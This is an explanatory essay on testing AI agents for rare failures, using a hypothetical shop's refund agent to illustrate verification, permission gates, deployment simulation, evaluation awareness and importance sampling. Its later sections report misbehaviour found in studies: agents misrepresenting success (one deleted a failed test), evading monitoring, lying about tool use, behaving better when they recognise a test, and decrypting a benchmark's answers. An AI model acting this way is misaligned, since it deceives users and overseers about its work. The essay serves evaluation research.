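These tools have improved a great deal. The original aircraft proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that allowed about two minutes per problem. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

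The networks in the contest ranged from about 100 parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million, compared with billions in the shop's model. The largest classifies photographs. Two others use the transformer design that language models also use, but their designers had reduced them to about 70,000 parameters to make them easier to verify, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. The property to prove was that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range, so each proof covers one photograph and nearly identical versions of it.

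Larger networks can be much harder to verify. One of the organisers ran the winning tool on 60,000 properties of six image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, and it left about 5% unsettled. Widening one network raised the unsettled share from 6.6% to 14.3%.

The problem closest to the shop's involved a network of about 4,000 parameters that sorts messages, for example by whether the customer is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each message into a list of numbers, 30 of which the network uses. The researchers reworded each message in many ways, drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all the versions, and sought a proof that the network labels every point in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model or any rewording that falls outside the box. The researchers suggest using verified networks like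 this one to screen messages before they reach a larger system, which seems sensible.

Researchers have begun to apply the approach to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes next-word checks on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, under tiny shifts in the numbers that represent the input. With a narrow safety margin, the method certified 54% of cases at one size of shift, but some of those certificates were false. A wider margin eliminated the false certificates but reduced the share of cases certified to 40%. Even if the method certified every case, each certificate would cover only one word, whereas the shop's agent writes hundreds in a session and acts on them.

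*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that engineers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That may well be right, especially if AI speeds up the work. The runner-up in the 2026 contest was a tool built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. But even a tool that could handle a model of any size would need an exact statement to prove.

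### Why mathematics is easier to check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check that every step follows from the ones before. The computer can check millions of lines, and nobody has to follow the argument to trust the result. People only need to read the statement being proved and confirm that it matches what they meant. This is possible because every term in a statement like "there are infinitely many primes" has an exact definition.

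"The agent does no harm" has no full definition. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be. For any given input, the question is "did the model do the right thing?" In one example, a person asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. The right answer depends on who is asking and what they will do next, and the message may include neither. Even the narrower property of treating equivalent messages alike lacks a full definition. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of how changes in wording affect meaning.

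Verification tools can also be wrong. In the contest, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They hope to eventually require each tool to supply a proof that another program can check, much as Lean checks mathematical proofs.

Parts of the shop's problem can be stated exactly, such as "Refunds go only to the card that paid." But "The agent changes an address only when the customer wants it changed" is not exact, because somebody has to interpret what the customer wrote.

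### Rules around the model

A developer can check an exact statement completely if it builds the rule into ordinary software outside the model. Suppose the shop's agent has no direct access to the payment system. To issue a refund, it fills in a form with two fields, an order number and an amount in whole pence. A short conventional program, the gate, rejects anything that doesn't fit this format and pays only if all of these conditions hold:

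1. The order belongs to the customer who is logged in.
2. The amount, plus any earlier refunds on the order, is no more than the customer paid.
3. The amount is between 1p and £50.
4. The day's refunds, including this one, come to no more than £100,000.

The money always returns to the original card because the form has no field for another one. The four conditions have 16 combinations, and the gate should issue the refund in one and block it in the other 15. An engineer can test all 16 in under a second, try every amount from 1p to £50, and read the code. The customer's wording no longer affects these rules, because the gate receives only an order number and an amount, even if the agent misunderstood a message or obeyed a fraudster.

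Even here, the engineer must think about more than one session at a time. If the day's total is £99,940 and two sessions each request £50 at the same moment, both may read the old total and pass the check, taking the shop to £100,040. Tests that run one request at a time would miss this. The engineer can prevent it by making the gate read, check and update the total in a single step that no other request can interrupt, and engineers know how to verify that too.

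The cap keeps the shop's losses from wrongful refunds to at most £100,000 a day. Without it, the shop would lose £10 million in a day if every session ended in a wrongful £50 refund. The shop can also replace the model without checking the gate again.

The developer can restrict database access in the same way, by giving the agent a key for each session that opens only the logged-in customer's record. Together, the key and the gate block most of the ways the serious failures on the shop's list could happen. Some awkward cases remain, such as a couple who share an account or a gift order that contains the recipient's address. The agent could still make an edit the customer never asked for, since the key opens that customer's record.

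Rules like these can get in the way of legitimate refunds. A customer who has closed the card they paid with will need a human to arrange the refund, and on a busy day after Christmas, refunds could reach the cap by noon. Still, a developer who can run only a few tests should probably build the rules first and then test what the rules still allow.

### Time, access and computing power in 2026

The shop's developer can run its own agent as often as it likes, but outside evaluators of the most capable models often can't. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the company caps the number of requests, so they quickly reach the limit.

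Suppose a connection allows 60 sessions a minute and four teams share it equally. Each team can run 108,000 sessions in five days. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 36,000, well short of the shop's target. In three weeks, each team could run about 454,000 sessions, and if none failed, the limit would be one in 151,000, which meets the target.

The tests are also becoming more expensive. Larger tests use more computing power, and models now score so highly on many routine cybersecurity tests that evaluators need harder ones. A company that builds evaluations told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models must find serious, unpublished software flaws. The company said that to do this responsibly, it would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

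Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, says testers face short deadlines and limited access because companies admit them voluntarily. Testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. METR's own published work includes a narrow review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

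Access has since improved, at least at one company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from another organisation that tests models, welcomes such arrangements but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Working inside the company removes some obstacles, but evaluators still have limited time and must choose what to check.

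### How to spend a fixed budget

The most natural choice is to test situations in proportion to how often they occur in real use. Only a sample chosen this way directly gives an upper limit on the live failure rate, and it keeps developers from spending weeks on problems that customers never have. In *Claude's new auto eval tool* (2026), Husain, an engineer who teaches AI evaluation, describes trying an Anthropic tool on the conversations of an apartment-leasing assistant. The tool recommended testing the rules for transferring calls before he had read any of them, so he couldn't tell whether the assistant had that problem or whether it was worth his time. He argues for reading real data first, which seems right. A new agent has no conversations yet, but the shop could read those of its human support staff.

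The drawback is that most of the budget goes on sessions in which nothing goes wrong. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes this problem in tests of robots and drones, whose failures tend to occur in unusual combinations of conditions. For the shop, one such combination is a household in which two customers share a name and an address. If one session in 10,000 involves such a household and the agent always fails in those sessions, they alone produce ten times as many failures as the shop tolerates. To bring them down to the tolerated rate, the agent must fail in no more than one in ten of them. Showing this takes about 30 tests without a failure if the developer creates such households deliberately, but about 300,000 if it waits for them to turn up in an ordinary sample.

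This saving depends on knowing that the households exist and roughly how common they are. It also applies to only one source of failure, so the rest of the traffic needs its own tests. DNV recommends aiming some tests where failures seem likely and drawing the rest from normal conditions, in case the developer has misjudged where they occur.

Another way to choose is by severity. The shop can correct a wrong refund of £50 with an apology and another £50. If the agent gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner, nobody can undo it. A developer that cares about the worst outcomes would test disclosures far more heavily than their frequency suggests. It would test both situations that Anthropic distinguishes, people who set out to cause harm and people whose innocent requests carry a high risk of it. For the shop, those would be a caller trying to get someone else's address and an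 honest customer asking where a gift has gone. This approach is limited because testers can only rank the harms they have thought of.

Developers have reason to focus on what they have just changed, because they have the least evidence about it. If the shop has raised the refund limit or connected a new courier's tracking service, an hour spent testing that will probably reveal more than another hour testing questions about opening times. New tests are also harder to prepare for. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. But a change can also affect seemingly unrelated behaviour, as when giving models a warmer tone made them less accurate, so developers need to keep some of the old tests.

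With the gate in place, the shop's developer could reasonably spend perhaps half the budget in proportion to real traffic, most of the rest on disclosures and unwanted edits, and a smaller reserve on whatever changed last. These shares are rough guesses, but the developer does need a precise definition of a pass. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass or a failure, and to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful answers. If needless refusals didn't count, an agent that refused every refund and never looked up an order would be rated the safest.

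## Making tests resemble real use

The shop's developer has to know what real traffic looks like to test in proportion to it. A system's usage distribution is the mix of inputs and situations that occur in real use, and how often each occurs. Coverage is how much of that mix the tests represent. If a test suite covers the hard cases very well but the ordinary ones hardly at all, its failure rate is a poor predictor of what customers will experience.

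### Why the mix of inputs changes the rate

Imagine that the shop has only two kinds of session. In an ordinary session, a customer asks about their own order. In an impostor session, somebody tries to get at another customer's order or address. Impostors account for one live session in 1,000. The agent fails in one ordinary session in a million and in one impostor session in 200. Its failure rate in use is the average of the two, weighted by how common they are:

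0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.005 ≈ 0.000006

That is 0.6 failures in 100,000 sessions, which the shop would accept. But testers like hard cases, so they might write a suite in which half the sessions involve an impostor. In that suite the agent fails 250 times in 100,000 sessions, more than 400 times its failure rate in real use.

An inflated rate is harmful mainly because it may move in the wrong direction when the agent changes. For example, a new version might halve the failures with impostors, to one in 400, but start opening the wrong order in one of every 50,000 ordinary sessions.

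| Serious failures per 100,000 sessions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| In the test suite | 250 | 126 |
| In live use | 0.6 | 2.2 |

On the test suite, the agent looks twice as good as before, but the shop goes from about one serious failure a day to more than four. The developer can correct for this by measuring each kind of session separately and weighting the results by each kind's share of real use. This requires a complete list of the kinds, a good estimate of each share, and enough ordinary sessions to detect a failure that occurs once in 50,000.

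Real products show the same mismatch. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced forbidden content in ordinary ChatGPT traffic and on "challenging prompts", which are real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave.

| Forbidden content | On challenging prompts | In real use, per 100,000 replies |
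|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The two columns do not differ by a constant factor. The failure rate on challenging prompts is about 1,200 times the rate in real use for violence and about 60 times for sexual content. For non-violent crime, the challenging prompts produced no failures, although the model helped with such crimes in about one in 9,000 real replies.

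A score can also change because of the prompts themselves. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the share of acceptable replies to the challenging prompts about hate fell from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, and its rules allow such translations.

### Writing realistic tests by hand

A developer with no records of real use has to construct realistic test cases. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends first mapping all the categories of request and then choosing a suitable number of cases from each. The cases should vary as real customers do, including both vague and explicit requests and both honest and malicious users. A team that generates extra cases with a model should start from good examples and check the results against real user logs and with people who know the business.

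The test environment needs as much care as the messages. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions, while keeping the test isolated from live services. Memory could easily matter for the shop, because a customer who complained last week may write only "still nothing". An agent with access to last week's conversation will behave differently from one that starts fresh.

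Even careful testers tend to write tidier messages than customers do, and they can only vary the details they think of. Past conversations between customers and human support staff are a better starting point, but people may write differently to a machine than to a person, and those transcripts don't show what the agent would have done next. Once the shop has run an agent for a while, it can use that agent's sessions instead.

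### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has developed a method for this, which it calls deployment simulation. The idea is to take real conversations with the current model and find out what the new model would have replied at the same point. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. *Sample.* Pick user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
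2. *Regenerate.* Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. *Audit.* Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. *Estimate.* Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. *Compare.* After release, apply the same grading procedure to real traffic and see how close the forecast was.

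If the shop wanted to replace the model in its agent, it could take 300,000 of last month's sessions, cut each one off at a random customer message and let the new model answer. Couples who share an account, customers who type in capitals and customers who change their minds halfway through would appear about as often as they really do, without testers having to think of them. The shop could then solve some coverage problems by running more sessions, which takes more computing time.

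Comparing forecasts with results after release seems to me the most valuable step. Developers can check a forecast of 12 failures in 100,000 replies against real use, but a conventional test score is hard to prove wrong because it isn't a prediction about use. If a developer publishes its forecasts, others can judge how far to trust the next one.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4). They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying information. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some involving forbidden content and others dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool.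 An AI grader labelled each reply, so the results depend heavily on its accuracy.

The GPT-5.4 test is the most convincing because the forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It revised them on 20 April, after the release, because it had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day.

 

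### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine of the categories were tested with both the simulation and challenging prompts. In these categories, 13 of the real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 across the releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%), which is close to chance.

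Extremism accounts for part of the gap. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts were in that category, where every model scored zero failures and the prompts therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was still more accurate, with nine out of ten cases right against seven for the prompts, but ten cases are too few to say how large its advantage is. When small changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

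Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that, and others much worse:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
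|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means that the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. If the shop's forecast were one serious failure in 100,000 sessions and were too low by the same factor, the shop would have 42 serious failures a day instead of two.

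A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is somewhat reassuring because large changes matter most, but a developer learns which rates have changed only after release.

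The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real trial. It would have exposed calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the whole period, so the result is little evidence of how the audit would handle subtler problems. For GPT-5.4, the team calculated that a clean audit of 700,000 real conversations could rule out a new behaviour with a rate of about 2.9 in 100,000, which is about three times what the shop tolerates. The calculation assumes that the audit catches any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times. At that rate, one would expect 20 cases, and the chance of getting fewer than ten is only 0.5%.

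### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the copy of the product is imperfect or because the new model's users behave differently from the old one's. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the traffic were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates beyond chance had to come from imperfections in the copy.

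Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and real use. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the software in the real product, and says it has since addressed this. The shop could run the same check before it tests a new model, by replaying its current agent on that agent's own sessions. If the failure rate differs from the one on record, the simulation needs repair.

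Changing traffic contributed less, but it may be harder to fix. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models. OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in traffic may not explain all of that variation. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have been a better sample. The shop's traffic is also seasonal, so a simulation based on November's orders would include few of the gift returns that arrive in January.

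The method also tests only one reply at a time. If the new model's reply to a shop customer includes a question that the old model's reply didn't, the record contains no answer to it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, longer simulations did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but those experiments simulated chats. An agent that issues refunds may go wrong gradually over several steps, so I would not assume the finding carries over.

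Counting by reply also makes the target stricter. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a session at the shop contains ten replies and a serious failure involves one of them, one failure in 100,000 sessions is one in a million replies, five times rarer than OpenAI's limit. The shop could reach this target by replaying more messages. By the rule of three, it would need three million replies without a serious failure, about a day and a half of its traffic, but much rarer failures call for a deliberate search.

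### Tools whose contents have changed

Replaying a chat requires only the text, but replaying an agent's session also requires whatever its tools would have returned, which may no longer exist. Suppose a customer asked for a refund in October and the old agent issued it. If the developer replays the session in December, the new agent looks up the order, sees that the refund has already gone out, and declines. The developer doesn't learn how the new agent would have handled the original request. Connecting the agent to the live payment system would be worse, because the test could send out real money.

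OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, so it could repeat a result when the new agent made the same request. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool requests and responses, and read-only access to some network services.

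To test how realistic the simulations were, they showed a third model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. With none of these aids, the simulation passed for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it passed 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones, which I find more persuasive than the judge's results.

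A simulated response can be plausible but wrong. If a model simulates the shop's database, it will probably generate an order with one customer at one address, and the test will omit the household in which two people share a name. For its own records, the shop would do better to restore a backup of the database from the moment of the original session and use the model to simulate outside services, such as the courier's tracking page. Testers can also check the restored copy to see what the agent changed, which the conversation alone may not show.

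### Public conversations for outside testers

Companies don't share the private conversations they collect, so outside evaluators OpenAI might want to convince generally can't run this test. Williams and colleagues therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

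The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That is surprisingly good for conversations at least two years old. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which some graders rely on. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

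WildChat comes from ChatGPT users, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', and it contains no refunds or customer records. Public data on agents is starting to appear. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. An outside group measured these rates without the developers' private logs, but an outside tester of the shop's agent would still need the shop's own sessions.

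### Recognising a test

Realistic inputs also matter because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness.

In the OpenAI study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and classified each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. The clues in the conventional tests were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

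Those percentages measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that they don't show whether the model noticed while it was working. Researchers can look for evidence of that in the model's written reasoning. In tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. This measure may understate awareness, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

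Models' awareness of being tested has grown quickly. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. This awareness can also arise without developers aiming for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI described an example from the training of the company's o3 model. During a stage meant only to improve the model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

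Simulated traffic largely avoids the problem of models suspecting a test, but it contains few of the situations that worry developers most. In a comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked what makes models suspicious in simulated traffic, and whether those situations are the ones that matter for safety. The reply mentioned tool errors and other surprises, in both real and simulated sessions. At the shop, a stranger's real request for a woman's new address may look like a test.

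### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppose the shop's agent treats a share *a* of its test sessions as tests and never fails in those, but behaves in the rest as it would with customers. Only the remaining sessions are evidence about real use, so 300,000 clean sessions count as 300,000 × (1 − *a*). If *a* is 90%, that leaves 30,000 sessions, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. If *a* is 98.9%, the limit is one in 1,100. But *a* includes only sessions in which recognising the test prevents failures that would otherwise have happened, so a model that recognises every test and behaves the same regardless has an *a* of zero, and all its sessions still count.

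Several experiments have tried to measure that effect, with conflicting results. Some of the strongest evidence comes from steering, in which researchers identify patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to an idea, then weaken or strengthen them. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weakening a pattern linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour in tests depended on suspecting a test, although such a pattern may also influence other things.

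In other studies, the effect is weak or reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who describe recognising a test and acting on that recognition as abilities that vary independently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarises steering experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which the size and direction of the change in behaviour differed between models.

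Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked metagaming, their term for reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the work. Between the end of o3's ability training and its released version, metagaming and misaligned actions both rose in one test and fell in another. In the first test, o3 learns that a high score will stop its release. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the second, which tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The second result may be a real improvement, or the model may have stopped writing such thoughts down. OpenAI was still working on how to tell the difference.

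*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) may explain some of the disagreement. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning or a restriction. All six behaved worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, while giving it a false purpose worsened them. If the paper is right, the developer should worry less about whether the agent suspects a test and more about what it thinks the testers want. An agent that believes the shop is testing its helpfulness might push past a fraud warning that it would respect with a real customer.

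Results from a newer model complicate this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was from a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The line may have worked because it hints at the test's purpose as well as mentioning a test, which would fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of peralice's tests but exploited the flaws in a more ordinary programming task, so its good scores may not carry over to real work.

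A model's ability scores can also be distorted when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model realised it was working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and decrypted the answers. Its correct answers in those cases are not evidence that it can search the web.

Developers now report models' awareness of being tested in their system cards, the documents that describe a model and its tests, but the effect of that awareness is harder to find there. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and these linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.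 According to cheema, the card gives little or no information on whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct a failure rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

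### Uses with no past to replay

In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* listed deployment simulation among the company's methods. The method works best when the new system does the same job as the old one for the same people. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of similar models, so they are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

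OpenAI gave its staff a new model that could work on its own for long periods, then paused this internal use after a series of incidents. It built new tests from the failures it had observed and found that improving the model's results on them also made the model safer in use. It concluded that tests should match real sessions in length as well as content. But OpenAI had those long sessions to learn from only because its staff had already been using the model.

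The shop would face a small version of this problem if it raised the agent's refund limit from £50 to £500. Its records contain no session in which the agent could have paid out £500. Honest customers would bring it larger disputes, and fraudsters who had ignored a £50 limit might start to target it. The old sessions would still be useful for everything else, and the developer could test the new requests separately, as it would the households in which two customers share a name. If the new requests make up 1% of traffic, a failure rate of one in 1,000 among them would use up the shop's allowance. Ruling out that rate would take only 3,000 clean sessions, but somebody would have to invent them, and the 1% is a guess about customers who have not yet written in.

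## Searching for rare failures

A failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million random tests (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). The shop handles 10 million sessions every 50 days, so its customers would encounter this failure about seven times a year. That is far below the two serious failures a day that the shop tolerates, but it is too many if each one gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner.

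Published test results often leave room for much higher failure rates than this. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be one in 930. Testers can do better than random sampling, but every method requires them to know or assume something about where the failures are.

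### Testing risky sessions more often

Suppose the shop's serious failures all happen in sessions about gifts, where the order contains somebody else's address. Gifts come up in one session in 1,000, and the agent fails in one gift session in 100, so the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a tester needs about 300,000 randomly sampled sessions, which cost £30,000, or about 300 gift sessions, which cost £30. The saving depends on knowing or guessing where the problem is, as with the households in which two customers share a name.

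Importance sampling lets a tester oversample risky sessions and still recover the real failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability of session x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x), so a failure counts for less if the test made that kind of session more common than it really is. The estimated rate over n tests is

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

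where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the developer runs 2,000 sessions, half of them about gifts, and sees ten failures, all in gift sessions. Gift sessions are 500 times more common in the test than in real use, so each failure counts as 0.002 of a failure. The ten failures add up to 0.02, and dividing by 2,000 sessions gives the correct failure rate of one in 100,000.

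However, a single failure among the 1,000 ordinary sessions would count as almost 2 failures and raise the estimate about a hundredfold. Even if none of them fail, the failure rate in ordinary sessions could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three. The estimate of one in 100,000 therefore depends on the developer having good reasons to think that ordinary sessions are safe.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on three very small language models. A model "failed" if, given a random string of text, its top choice for the next word fragment was one particular fragment. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs for each kind of text, then picked fragments with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method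 only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the chosen fragment more likely, using the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. These methods gave the best estimates overall. But the test was artificial, since a developer worried about a single word fragment could filter it out. Wu and Hilton also knew p(x) exactly because they had defined the random text, whereas the shop has to estimate it from records.

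The method also fails if the search doesn't find any failing input. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error would do more harm. For disclosures of addresses, the shop would presumably prefer an overestimate.

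### Running the same request many times

Some failures depend less on the request than on chance, because a model picks its words at random. A test that runs each request once will miss most of these failures.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 90 safety prompts, first three times each and then 100 times each, at temperature zero. For every model, the share of prompts with no failure was lower in the longer test, partly because extra runs give each prompt more chances to fail. More usefully, models with similar scores in the short test could have quite different failure rates in the long one.

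The comparison also depended on what counted as a failure. Google's Gemma 3N failed about four times as often as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful replies counted, 11 times as often when failures to refuse also counted, and 2.5 times as often when gibberish counted as well.

Broadwater found that the estimates stabilised after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, but this applies to failures that occur in several percent of runs. If a prompt causes a failure once in 10,000 runs, 50 runs will include no failures 99.5% of the time.

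In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they first took one reply built from the model's most likely words, then sampled 10,000 replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one, 10,000 replies each |
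|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
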